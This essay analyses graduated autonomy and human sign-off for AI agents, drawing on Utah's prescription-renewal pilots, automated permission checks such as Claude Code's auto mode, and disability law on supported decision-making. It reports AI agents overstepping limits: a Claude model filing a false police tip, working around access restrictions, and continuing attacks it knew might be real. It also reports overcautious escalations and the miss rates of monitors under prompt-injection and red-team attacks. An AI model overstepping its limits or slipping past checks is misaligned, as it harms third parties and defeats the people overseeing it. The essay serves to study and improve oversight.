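Gin, O'Sullivan, Hauer and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI tools used in medical education, such as software that screens applications to medical school. They propose judging a tool's ability, integrity and benevolence separately for each task. Ability is how accurately the tool does the task. Integrity covers transparency and honesty, including whether users can find out where an answer came from. Benevolence is how well the tool fits the ethical principles of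 the profession. The article doesn't test whether using this framework leads to better decisions about AI.

An agent's benevolence depends largely on what its developer chose to build. Suppose a company earns a fee for each renewal and adjusts its agent to approve more borderline requests. The agent may be as accurate as before on ordinary cases, and its record of agreement with physicians may barely change, but patients would have good reason to trust it less. A record of past decisions is mainly evidence of ability, so someone has to examine the other two qualities separately.

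The comparison with trainees has limits. A supervisor who has seen a trainee handle ten admissions can make a fair guess about a slightly different eleventh, because people who can do one can usually do the other. An agent may handle thousands of standard cases and then fail on one that a student would get right, which is a reason to define an agent's activities more narrowly than a trainee's.

### The rules of Utah's pilots

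Utah has put graduated autonomy into contracts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the state's clinical pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule". A company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance, however long its pilot has been running.

Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, for people who already take them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a licensed physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. The required rate of agreement with the agent is more than 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the fact, and the required rate rises to more than 99%, which allows at most nine. After that, they check a random sample each month. The stricter standard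 in the second stage makes sense because no physician is there to stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. How much 250 or 1,000 cases can prove about the agent's reliability is a separate question.

The table below compares the rules for two more pilots. Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, while Nolla Health's may diagnose mild acne in adults and start treatment with creams and gels. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reported that Nolla won approval in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two other pilots added at the same time, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

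| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off stage | A physician reviews each renewal until 250 prescriptions have gone through in that medication group | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Condition for moving on | The 250 prescriptions and the state's approval; the contract tracks agreement but sets no minimum | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
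| Second stage | Physicians review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | Physicians review decisions weekly, afterwards |
| Long-term stage | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event |

A hard stop is a condition that forces the software to block a case or hand it to a person. According to Bruce, Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients and its second covers the next 400, but the state's FAQ describes a record built over hundreds of cases before the first move between stages.

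Doctronic's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, required review for the first 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule, and each medication group now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own. Reports have disagreed about the threshold. Medical Economics described it in January as 250 in each drug class, which matches the current rule but not the contract as signed.

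The amendment brings the pilot closer to ten Cate's principle, since 250 good renewals of blood pressure drugs are weak evidence about antidepressants. It also makes the first stage much longer. The contract's drug list has at least nine categories, so if those are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 filled prescriptions before every drug could leave the first stage. The groups would still be broad, since the "metabolic" category includes drugs for diabetes, gout and osteoporosis.

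The state says it demands more evidence where the risk is greater, but its pass marks don't obviously follow that rule. Nolla's agent starts new treatments, which the state considers the greater responsibility, yet it needs only 95% agreement, while Legion's needs more than 98%. Nolla's other conditions partly make up for this, because two physicians check each prescription instead of one and the permitted drugs are low-risk treatments applied to the skin. Doctors may also agree less often about how bad someone's acne is than about whether to continue an antidepressant.

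### Cases that always go to a person

However good an agent's record, the contracts keep some cases away from it:

- Doctronic's agent must escalate when the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, when information conflicts, or when the drug may be causing a complication.
- Legion's must escalate suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania and pregnancy.
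- Nolla's must block or escalate patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, and known contraindications or organ impairment.
- In all three pilots, patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal by Doctronic's or Legion's agent to a physician.

No pilot covers controlled substances. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed further limits for Doctronic's riskier drugs. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for instance, the agent would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that, however many renewals had gone well. The Office also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since done so.

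These rules work only if the agent has the relevant facts. The Office says that Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on Azra Bihorac's health care blog, Nonalgorithmic, points out that the drug's safe use depends on blood tests. The article quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found no public evidence that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The patient may also not know that a blood test was abnormal or is overdue.

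### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the results Utah published in May 2026 from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommendations. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

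In a thousand such cases, the agent would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would accept about 655 of them, the second would accept about 43 more, and neither would accept the remaining 22. Physicians would consider 87 of the 280 escalations unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the margin of error on the percentages behind these figures could be wide.

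Doctronic has publicly cited the more flattering figure, 97%. A second physician looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also read the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some. If unnecessary escalations count as disagreements, physicians agreed with only about 85% of the agent's decisions. Doctronic would miss Legion's 98% standard by any of these measures. Whether it met Nolla's 95% standard would depend on which measure the state used, so a pass mark needs a definition of agreement as well as a percentage.

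It also needs a human comparison. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors reading the same file often differ, a competent human doctor might fall short of 98% too. Doctors do seem to differ, since about two-thirds of the second physician's verdicts went against the first physician's request for more information.

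Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. In March, Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. The state has since published results and started an independent review. Ten volunteer clinicians were still working on that review by October, according to Nonalgorithmic's account of an investigation by the broadcaster KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, so it can't yet confirm or contradict the company's figures.

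The same investigation found that 13 of the renewals physicians had reviewed raised safety concerns, and that both physicians disagreed with the agent on these. They may belong to the 3% that neither physician accepted, since 13 is 3% of about 430. It is harder to tell how serious they were. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the disagreements up to then ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", but those ratings also came from Doctronic.

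Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and its agent completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That share is far below the 72% of cases in which the agent had recommended renewal, but the two figures cover different periods and probably count different things. Some patients may have given up or failed the identity check before the agent reached a decision. Anyone using the record to judge the agent needs to know which requests are missing from it and why.

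By the end of September, no more than two of Doctronic's medication groups could have reached 250 completed renewals. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months into the partnership, and no public report since then shows that any group has left that stage. The 12-month contract expired in October, and the state had to make a new decision for the pilot to continue. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running on 1 December. Nolla was approved only two months ago and is probably also in its first stage. No public evidence shows that Legion has moved past its first stage. As of December 2026, Utah has tested the supervised part of graduated autonomy much more than the autonomous part.

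### After the last stage

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, criticizes the later stages in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), objecting that staged pilots make human review episodic instead of continuous. Supporters would reply that the stages are meant to do this, but how much checking remains still matters. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets ten wrong. A random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample about a 35% chance. Sampling at these rates would reveal a large or lasting rise in errors, but could easily miss a small one for several months.

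A physician's name stays on every renewal even when no physician has read it. But under the Doctronic contract, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals. Although patients can still sue, the name provides less accountability than it appears to, at least until a court decides who is liable.

The pilots also don't lead to any permanent status. A contract lasts up to 12 months, and the state may extend it twice, so an agent that passed every stage would have at most three years before the ordinary rules applied again. A draft law that Utah published in November would keep autonomous systems within such temporary contracts. Under the draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient, so checking a sample or checking afterwards wouldn't count.

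A licence would give clinical AI a permanent status, and Utah suggests one possible form in its slides for the medical board. The FDA, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. Utah also lists three alternatives: requiring AI to work in collaboration with a physician, relying on evidence from structured trials, and regulating a system over its whole life, with checks for bias and declining performance. It presents all four as hypotheses for the board to evaluate.

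The residency is the part closest to entrustment, because the agent would have to show what it can do on real patients under supervision. A broad medical licence fits agents less well. It works partly because a doctor who has passed the exams and training can usually be relied on to notice when a case is beyond them, and nobody can assume the same about an agent that has passed a test on refills. A licence limited to particular drugs and kinds of patient would be safer, and would closely resemble Utah's present contracts without the expiry date.

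### When no rule governs the change

People usually relax sign-off much less formally. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval more often as they gained experience, and they also interrupted the agent more. They were in effect making ad hoc entrustment decisions. Each user judged from their own experience, without a pass mark, and could change their mind in the middle of a task.

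Letting programmers decide how much to trust an agent has advantages, because they know their own projects, see the agent's mistakes directly and suffer much of the harm if they trust it too soon. In Utah, the company decides how much to trust the agent, but patients bear the consequences. This is a good reason to require formal rules for the company and not for the programmers.

The study doesn't show that the users' confidence was justified. Some may have learned that the agent was reliable, while others may have grown tired of approving its actions. People who distrusted it may have stopped using it early, which would leave the experienced users more trusting as a group even if nobody had changed their mind. Automatic approval for a whole session also covers every kind of action, so a user who turns it on because the agent edits files well can also authorise it to delete a database. A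 team could keep most of the convenience by turning off sign-off for one type of action at a time and recording the reason each time.

### What should bring sign-off back

When an agent is given autonomy in stages, there has to be a way to withdraw it. Utah's newer treatment pilots, including Nolla's, pause the autonomous stages after a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The company must report the event to the state within 24 hours.

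A severe event is an obvious reason to pause the agent, but by then a patient has already come to harm. The number of pauses also depends on how many renewals a service handles. If one renewal in 10,000 leads to a severe event, a service with 1,000 renewals a year will probably run for years without a pause, while one with 100,000 will pause about ten times a year with the same agent. A fall in the agreement rate within the monthly sample or a rise in referrals from pharmacists would give an earlier warning and a fairer comparison between services. Doctronic already has to track these referrals from its second stage.

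Bringing full review back also requires enough physicians to do it. If a service handles 5,000 renewals a day and a physician spends two minutes on each case reviewed, checking 10% of them takes about two physicians working eight-hour shifts, and checking all of them takes about 21. A company that has cut its staff to match the lighter stage can't restore full review immediately, and patients may have to wait for medicine they need. The state could require companies to keep enough physicians on call, or to show in advance where they would send patients during a pause.

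### Whether an update voids the record

A record of good decisions may be a weaker guide to an agent's future decisions than to a trainee's, because the agent's developer can replace its underlying model or change its instructions. Doctronic's contract provides for feedback loops and regular updates, but its stages are based on the number of patients treated by "the system", regardless of version. Utah's draft law would at least require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they are running.

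Even a small adjustment to the agent can change how many doubtful renewals it approves. After physicians found some of its escalations too cautious, Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. In the thousand cases above, the ideal adjustment would turn the 87 unnecessary escalations into renewals and leave the other 193 escalations unchanged. But if the tuned agent also approved one in ten of those 193, it would add 19 doubtful renewals to the 22 that neither physician accepted, nearly doubling the total. The published record comes from the more cautious version, so it can't show whether this would happen.

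Starting the record again from zero after every update would be safe, but it would discourage companies from fixing known faults. A better rule would depend on the size of the change. After a correction to one drug's dosing rule, physicians could go back to reviewing decisions about that drug for a while. For a new underlying model, the company could run old cases through it and have physicians look at each decision that changed. Physicians could then sign off on new decisions for a limited period. Old cases aren't enough by themselves, because a new model may ask patients different questions, and a stored transcript can't show how they would have answered.

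### Who should supply the record

Doctronic benefits if its agent leaves the first stage, and it also employs the physicians whose judgements help decide when that happens. Each disagreement they record makes the agent look less ready. This doesn't mean the physicians are biased, and a company inventing a figure would be unlikely to choose 91% agreement. But choices about how to use the data can favour release without any dishonesty, as Doctronic's preference for the 97% figure shows.

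The state has tightened its rules since the pilot began. The Office says it verifies key figures itself, that outside evaluators will examine new proposals, and that audit firms and academic organisations will review decision logs in the treatment pilots. It also says its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate less. That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's financial interest in tuning its agent to escalate less, since each escalation takes a physician's time and a service that needs fewer physicians is cheaper to run.

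Taking the data entirely out of the company's hands would be impractical, because only the company sees every case and its physicians are well placed to stop a bad renewal today. But outsiders could reread a random sample that the state draws from the full log, including renewals that the company's physicians accepted and requests that never reached a decision. If they read each file before seeing what the agent or the first physician decided, their answers would also show how often doctors disagree, which the state needs to know to choose a sensible pass mark.

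## The case for an automated check that decides which actions need a person

Doctronic's pilot was small enough for physicians to review every renewal its agent recommended. But a programming agent can propose hundreds of actions in a day, most as minor as running a test. Supporters of an automated check think people can't usefully approve so many small steps. They want software to pass the safe actions and block the dangerous ones, while people judge the agent's plans and the exceptions.

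Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some evidence for dividing the work this way. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which may be hard to tell from a single command. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans. It doesn't prove that they judge plans well, because most single commands deserve approval and a user may reject a sound plan because they changed their mind. In a trial, Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

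### Recognising a consequential action in advance

The simplest method is a fixed list of what an agent may always do and what it may never do, perhaps with a spending limit. Such rules work instantly, and anyone can read them. But the harm a command does can depend on where it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that clears out old build files before rebuilding a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only temporary files, while in another it removes the source code and the project's history, so a list that goes by the command's name will be wrong about one of them.

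People also tend to loosen their lists as they tire of interruptions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to permit almost anything.

A cap on each payment can also miss small payments that add up, which is why Armesto and Kolb want limits on whole sequences of actions. If a shop's agent misread the returns policy and paid $40 each to 900 customers, the shop would lose $36,000 without breaching a $200 cap. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop the agent after 125 refunds. Many kinds of harm can't be added up this way. An agent could delete old files one by one, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could reconstruct last year's accounts.

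Another method is to score actions by severity and reversibility, as OpenAI's risk ratings for tools do. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk ones while keeping an operator informed, and waits for approval before taking any that are high-risk or irreversible. Software filters out proposals that break the organisation's policies before a reviewer sees them.

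Anthropic uses a finer scale to grade past sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. The two have to be separate because the user might have wanted those rows deleted. Scoring each step on its own has the same weakness as a spending limit, because many low-scoring steps can add up to a serious total.

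The most flexible method is to have a model read the action in context, including what the user asked for. The model can tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one, which neither a list nor a severity score can do. However, reading a command doesn't always reveal its effects. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool would damage a file, and paired each with a safe version with the same request and command. When they asked a model to predict the effects before deciding, harm occurred in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the model was cautious in general and also blocked 61.8% of the safe ones.

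Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records what changes and shows a model a short report. If the model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper left harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the matching safe tasks. This is a real advance for programming, but the method only works if a command's effects stay inside the copy. A company can't send an email to see how the customer reacts and then take it back. Wu and colleagues also didn't test harmful changes spread over several commands that each look innocent. A model that can see the earlier steps might notice the pattern, but their results don't show how often it would.

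### How auto mode works

Auto mode is Claude Code's version of a check that reads actions in context. In August 2026 it began to replace manual approval as the default, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, which handles each action as follows:

1. The software sorts the action. Reading and searching go ahead because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, on the reasoning that the user can review them later through version control. The user's own narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones.
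2. A separate model checks almost everything else, including system commands and web requests. Its first pass is a quick yes or no that errs towards blocking. If the first pass flags the action, a second pass reasons about it more carefully.
3. The model compares the action with more than twenty rules. These cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or stray passwords, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It then considers a few exceptions and whether the user authorised the action.
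4. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running with no user present, it stops.

Some actions are off limits even when the user asks for them. These "hard denies" include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

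The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to approve an action, and the material because it may contain hostile instructions. The drawback is that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one, the model can't check whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

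Sending blocked actions back to the agent also makes false alarms tolerable. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous and the check catches eight. At the same 0.4% rate, it would also block about 40 harmless actions, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. A person who had to rule on all 48 would soon get used to approving them, whereas an agent can try another route.

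Cursor, a rival programming tool, has a similar check. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It reviews only a small share of actions, because lists of permitted commands and a sandbox (a sealed environment) already cover most of them. It too returns its reasons to the agent, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Unlike Claude Code's checking model, Cursor's can open files in the project before deciding, which should help when a command's effects depend on what a file contains.

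Cursor's 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Cursor's figure is the share of all reviewed actions that were blocked, rightly or wrongly, while Anthropic's is the share of harmless actions that were wrongly blocked. Gomes and McPeak tested their check on 6,122 labelled examples from normal work and on invented dangerous cases, but they give no miss rate, so users know how rarely the check interrupts them but not how often it lets dangerous actions through.

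### How often auto mode is wrong

Published test results differ greatly. Anthropic has reported miss rates from its own tests and from attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Tester | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
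| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research | Attacks inserted into records of coding work | 12% before changes, 7% after |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 unsafe actions in response to ambiguous requests | 81% |

The 17% figure comes from real overreach by an agent, but is based on about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

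After Apollo's first attacks, Anthropic gave the checking model more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the improved check on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught, so the gain seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find failures. But ordinary use may be no easier for the check, because an overeager agent is usually doing something close to what the user wanted, while an attack may be plainly malicious.

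Ji and colleagues focused on that harder kind of case. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches of code, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Many requests left it unclear which items the user meant, but a fixed answer key specified what the agent had permission to touch. They tested auto mode as it stood in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, including 51 in a category that it doesn't examine. It missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine, or 70%, and blocked 32% of the sound actions it examined. Where the stakes were higher, it stopped 25% of unsafe actions instead of 12%, but it also stopped 35% of sound ones instead of 9%. It mostly blocked more actions of both kinds rather than distinguishing between them better. The check raised the share of requests that the agent completed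 safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues' result and Anthropic's 17% both suggest that auto mode has trouble judging how far a user's permission extends. Users can reduce the problem by naming exactly what the agent may delete, though they often turn to an agent because they don't want to work that out. The test doesn't show that auto mode misses 81% of dangerous actions in practice, because Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the task hard, used invented environments and tested one model. Anthropic has also changed the check since April.

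A different problem is that a command's text may not reveal all its effects. In October, Wu and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode with other companies' models as the agent and the checker, so their results concern the mode's design more than Claude's judgement. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of 682 programming tasks with the built-in check, and in 10.0% with Caper in its place. On the tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, Caper reduced the rate from 62.7% to 6.9%.

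Even a mediocre check can be worth running because it costs little. Caper took about three seconds to reach each decision, and the whole system cost about two cents per task. Suppose a check on refunds costs two cents and wrongly stops 0.4% of sound refunds, with each mistaken stop costing $10. If a wrong refund costs $500 and the check catches 83% of them, it pays for itself whenever the agent's error rate is above about one in 7,000. If it catches only 19%, the break-even rate is about one in 1,600. Adding an automated check is much easier to justify than removing the person who would otherwise have reviewed the action.

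### Whether an agent's own judgement is enough

A separate check may be needed because agents may not reliably stop at the right moment themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

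In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

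Claude's instructions had prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. Most people would know without a rule that they shouldn't invent evidence about a murder, and an agent needs the same kind of judgement in cases its instructions don't cover.

A gap in the instructions doesn't explain the other cases so easily. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. In September Anthropic had published a related finding about more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers changed a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking. An agent can fail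 to recognize that an action is consequential, or recognize this and continue anyway. Asking agents to report their doubts helps only with the second failure, and only if they stop.

These cases don't show how often agents misjudge their limits. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs went wrong. In some of the cybersecurity incidents, the models tried to stop. But even a low rate of such misjudgments would matter for agents that take millions of actions, and an agent that makes a mistake is poorly suited to catching it.

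An automated check might not have stopped the false tip either. Sending the tip cost nothing, so a spending limit would have missed it. A model reading it in context would have had to decide whether an instruction to perform example tasks covered messaging the police, and auto mode often gets such questions about permission wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter check on the company's own tests that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But that check is for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access, and this agent was meant to be on the web.

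### Limiting what an agent can reach

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. He would rely less on judging actions and more on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

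Willison's main worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material that it reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. The result is also little evidence about the check itself, because most of the protection in that test came from the models. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran without the check.

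Limiting access can prevent harm without a person, the agent or a checking model having to recognise the dangerous action. If a shop's payment system lets the agent return money only to the card that paid for the order, and never more than the purchase price, no hidden instruction can make the agent send $5,000 to a stranger. Limiting access can also reduce how many requests people have to handle. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

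The drawback of limiting access is that useful work often requires dangerous access. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. A refund agent must be able to pay refunds, and a prescribing agent must be able to send prescriptions. Limits on access can rule out payments to strangers, but they can't separate deserved refunds from undeserved ones. A sensible design would therefore remove any access the task doesn't need and use an automated check for the actions that remain possible. Cursor already combines access limits with such a check.

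Anthropic's response to the October findings supports Willison's order of priorities. The company made the bad actions impossible by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic still recommends that its customers have people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. AWS suggests giving the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasons, the likely impact and the history of the task. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request should pass to someone else or the system should fall back on a safe default.

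This advice assumes that someone can pick out the high-stakes changes. If the automated check does this, the reviewer never sees the ones it misses. A team can avoid that by requiring approval for every change to certain named systems, such as its payment records, regardless of the check's result. Fixed lists work better for naming systems than for sorting commands, because a team can usually name the few systems it most needs to protect, even if it can't foresee every way of damaging them.

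## What supported decision-making offers to the design of oversight

Auto mode is weakest at judging how far a user's permission extends, and sometimes the user hasn't decided that either. Disability lawyers have long worked on a related problem, how to help someone make a decision without taking it away from them. Their answer is supported decision-making, which they developed for people with conditions such as dementia, intellectual disabilities and mental illness. Very little of it concerns software, but anyone who designs sign-off also has to work out which decisions someone needs help with, and who prevails when the helper and the person helped disagree.

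### Guardianship and support

When people struggle to make decisions, courts have traditionally put someone else in charge. In the United States, the strongest form of this substitute decision-making is guardianship, in which a judge appoints a guardian to decide either certain matters, such as money, or everything. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making*, report that reforms meant to encourage limited guardianships had changed judges' behaviour very little. They cite a 1994 study in which most guardianship hearings lasted less than 15 minutes.

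*AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* (Kerr and Gruben, 2019) describes the usual order of reasoning for someone who makes health care decisions on a patient's behalf. The substitute should follow any wishes the patient expressed while still able to decide. If there are none, the substitute should choose in line with the patient's values, and only if nobody knows those should they weigh up the patient's best interests. Even if the substitute is conscientious, the patient still has no legal right to decide. Critics say this takes away the "dignity of risk", the freedom to make choices that other people think unwise.

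In supported decision-making, the person still decides. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, lists the kinds of help a supporter may give, such as finding information, explaining and comparing options, and telling others what the person has decided. One of her examples is Elyn Saks, a professor with schizophrenia. When her emergency hospital commitment ran out, Saks wanted to contest any further detention. Her father, a lawyer, urged her to stay voluntarily, because otherwise she would probably have to report a commitment on every application to practise law. She came to think he was exactly right.

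A guardian might have reached the same result, so the two arrangements can look alike from outside. They would have differed if Saks had listened to her father and still said no, because a guardian, unlike a supporter, could have overruled her.

### Article 12 and the dispute over substitution

The main legal source for this model is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which governments and disability organisations negotiated between 2002 and 2006. The article gives disabled people legal capacity, the power to make legally recognised decisions, on an equal basis with others. States must provide access to the support people need to use that power. They must also ensure that any measure affecting its use respects the person's "rights, will and preferences", is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, and lasts for the shortest time possible.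 An independent authority must review each measure regularly.

The article doesn't specify whether substitute decision-making may continue. *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in a commentary on the convention, traces this omission to the negotiations. Many governments wanted to keep substitution for exceptional cases, while an alliance of disability organisations wanted to abolish it. Each side could read the final wording as supporting its own position.

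Eight countries, including Canada and Australia, then declared that they understood the article to permit substitution or guardianship. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention disagreed and called for support to replace substitution altogether. As of 2018, no country had fully done so. Australia's declaration was still under discussion in 2026, when AFDO, a federation of disability organisations, devoted a section to it in its submission *Supported decision-making in NSW* (2026).

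Much of the disagreement concerns people who can't express a choice. The chair of the negotiations asked the alliance whether "100 per cent support" was really substitution. Its representative answered that a need for 100% support would become 99%, then 98%, and so on. That is a reasonable hope for someone who has never had the chance to decide anything, but much less convincing for someone in a permanent coma. Calling the arrangement support in that case hides the fact that somebody else is deciding. But abolitionists can point out that courts often use guardianship for people whose condition is far less severe.

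### How English law tests capacity

England and Wales still allow substitution, but only after a test. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can't make a decision if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, they are unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
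- communicate the decision by any means.

The Act sets a low bar for each. Someone understands the information if they can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures. Remembering it for a short time can be enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way, and of not deciding.

The law presumes that people have capacity. The tri.x guidance *Introduction, Purpose and Principles of the Act* explains that others may decide for someone over 16 only if they can show, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the person lacks capacity. An unwise choice does not by itself prove that someone lacks capacity.

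Capacity is also specific to a particular decision at a particular time. The mental health charity Mind notes in its guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005* that someone may be able to make simple decisions but not a complicated one, such as whether to move into a care home. When a person lacks capacity for a decision, whoever makes it for them must consider whether they might regain capacity, encourage them to take part, and take account of their past and present wishes.

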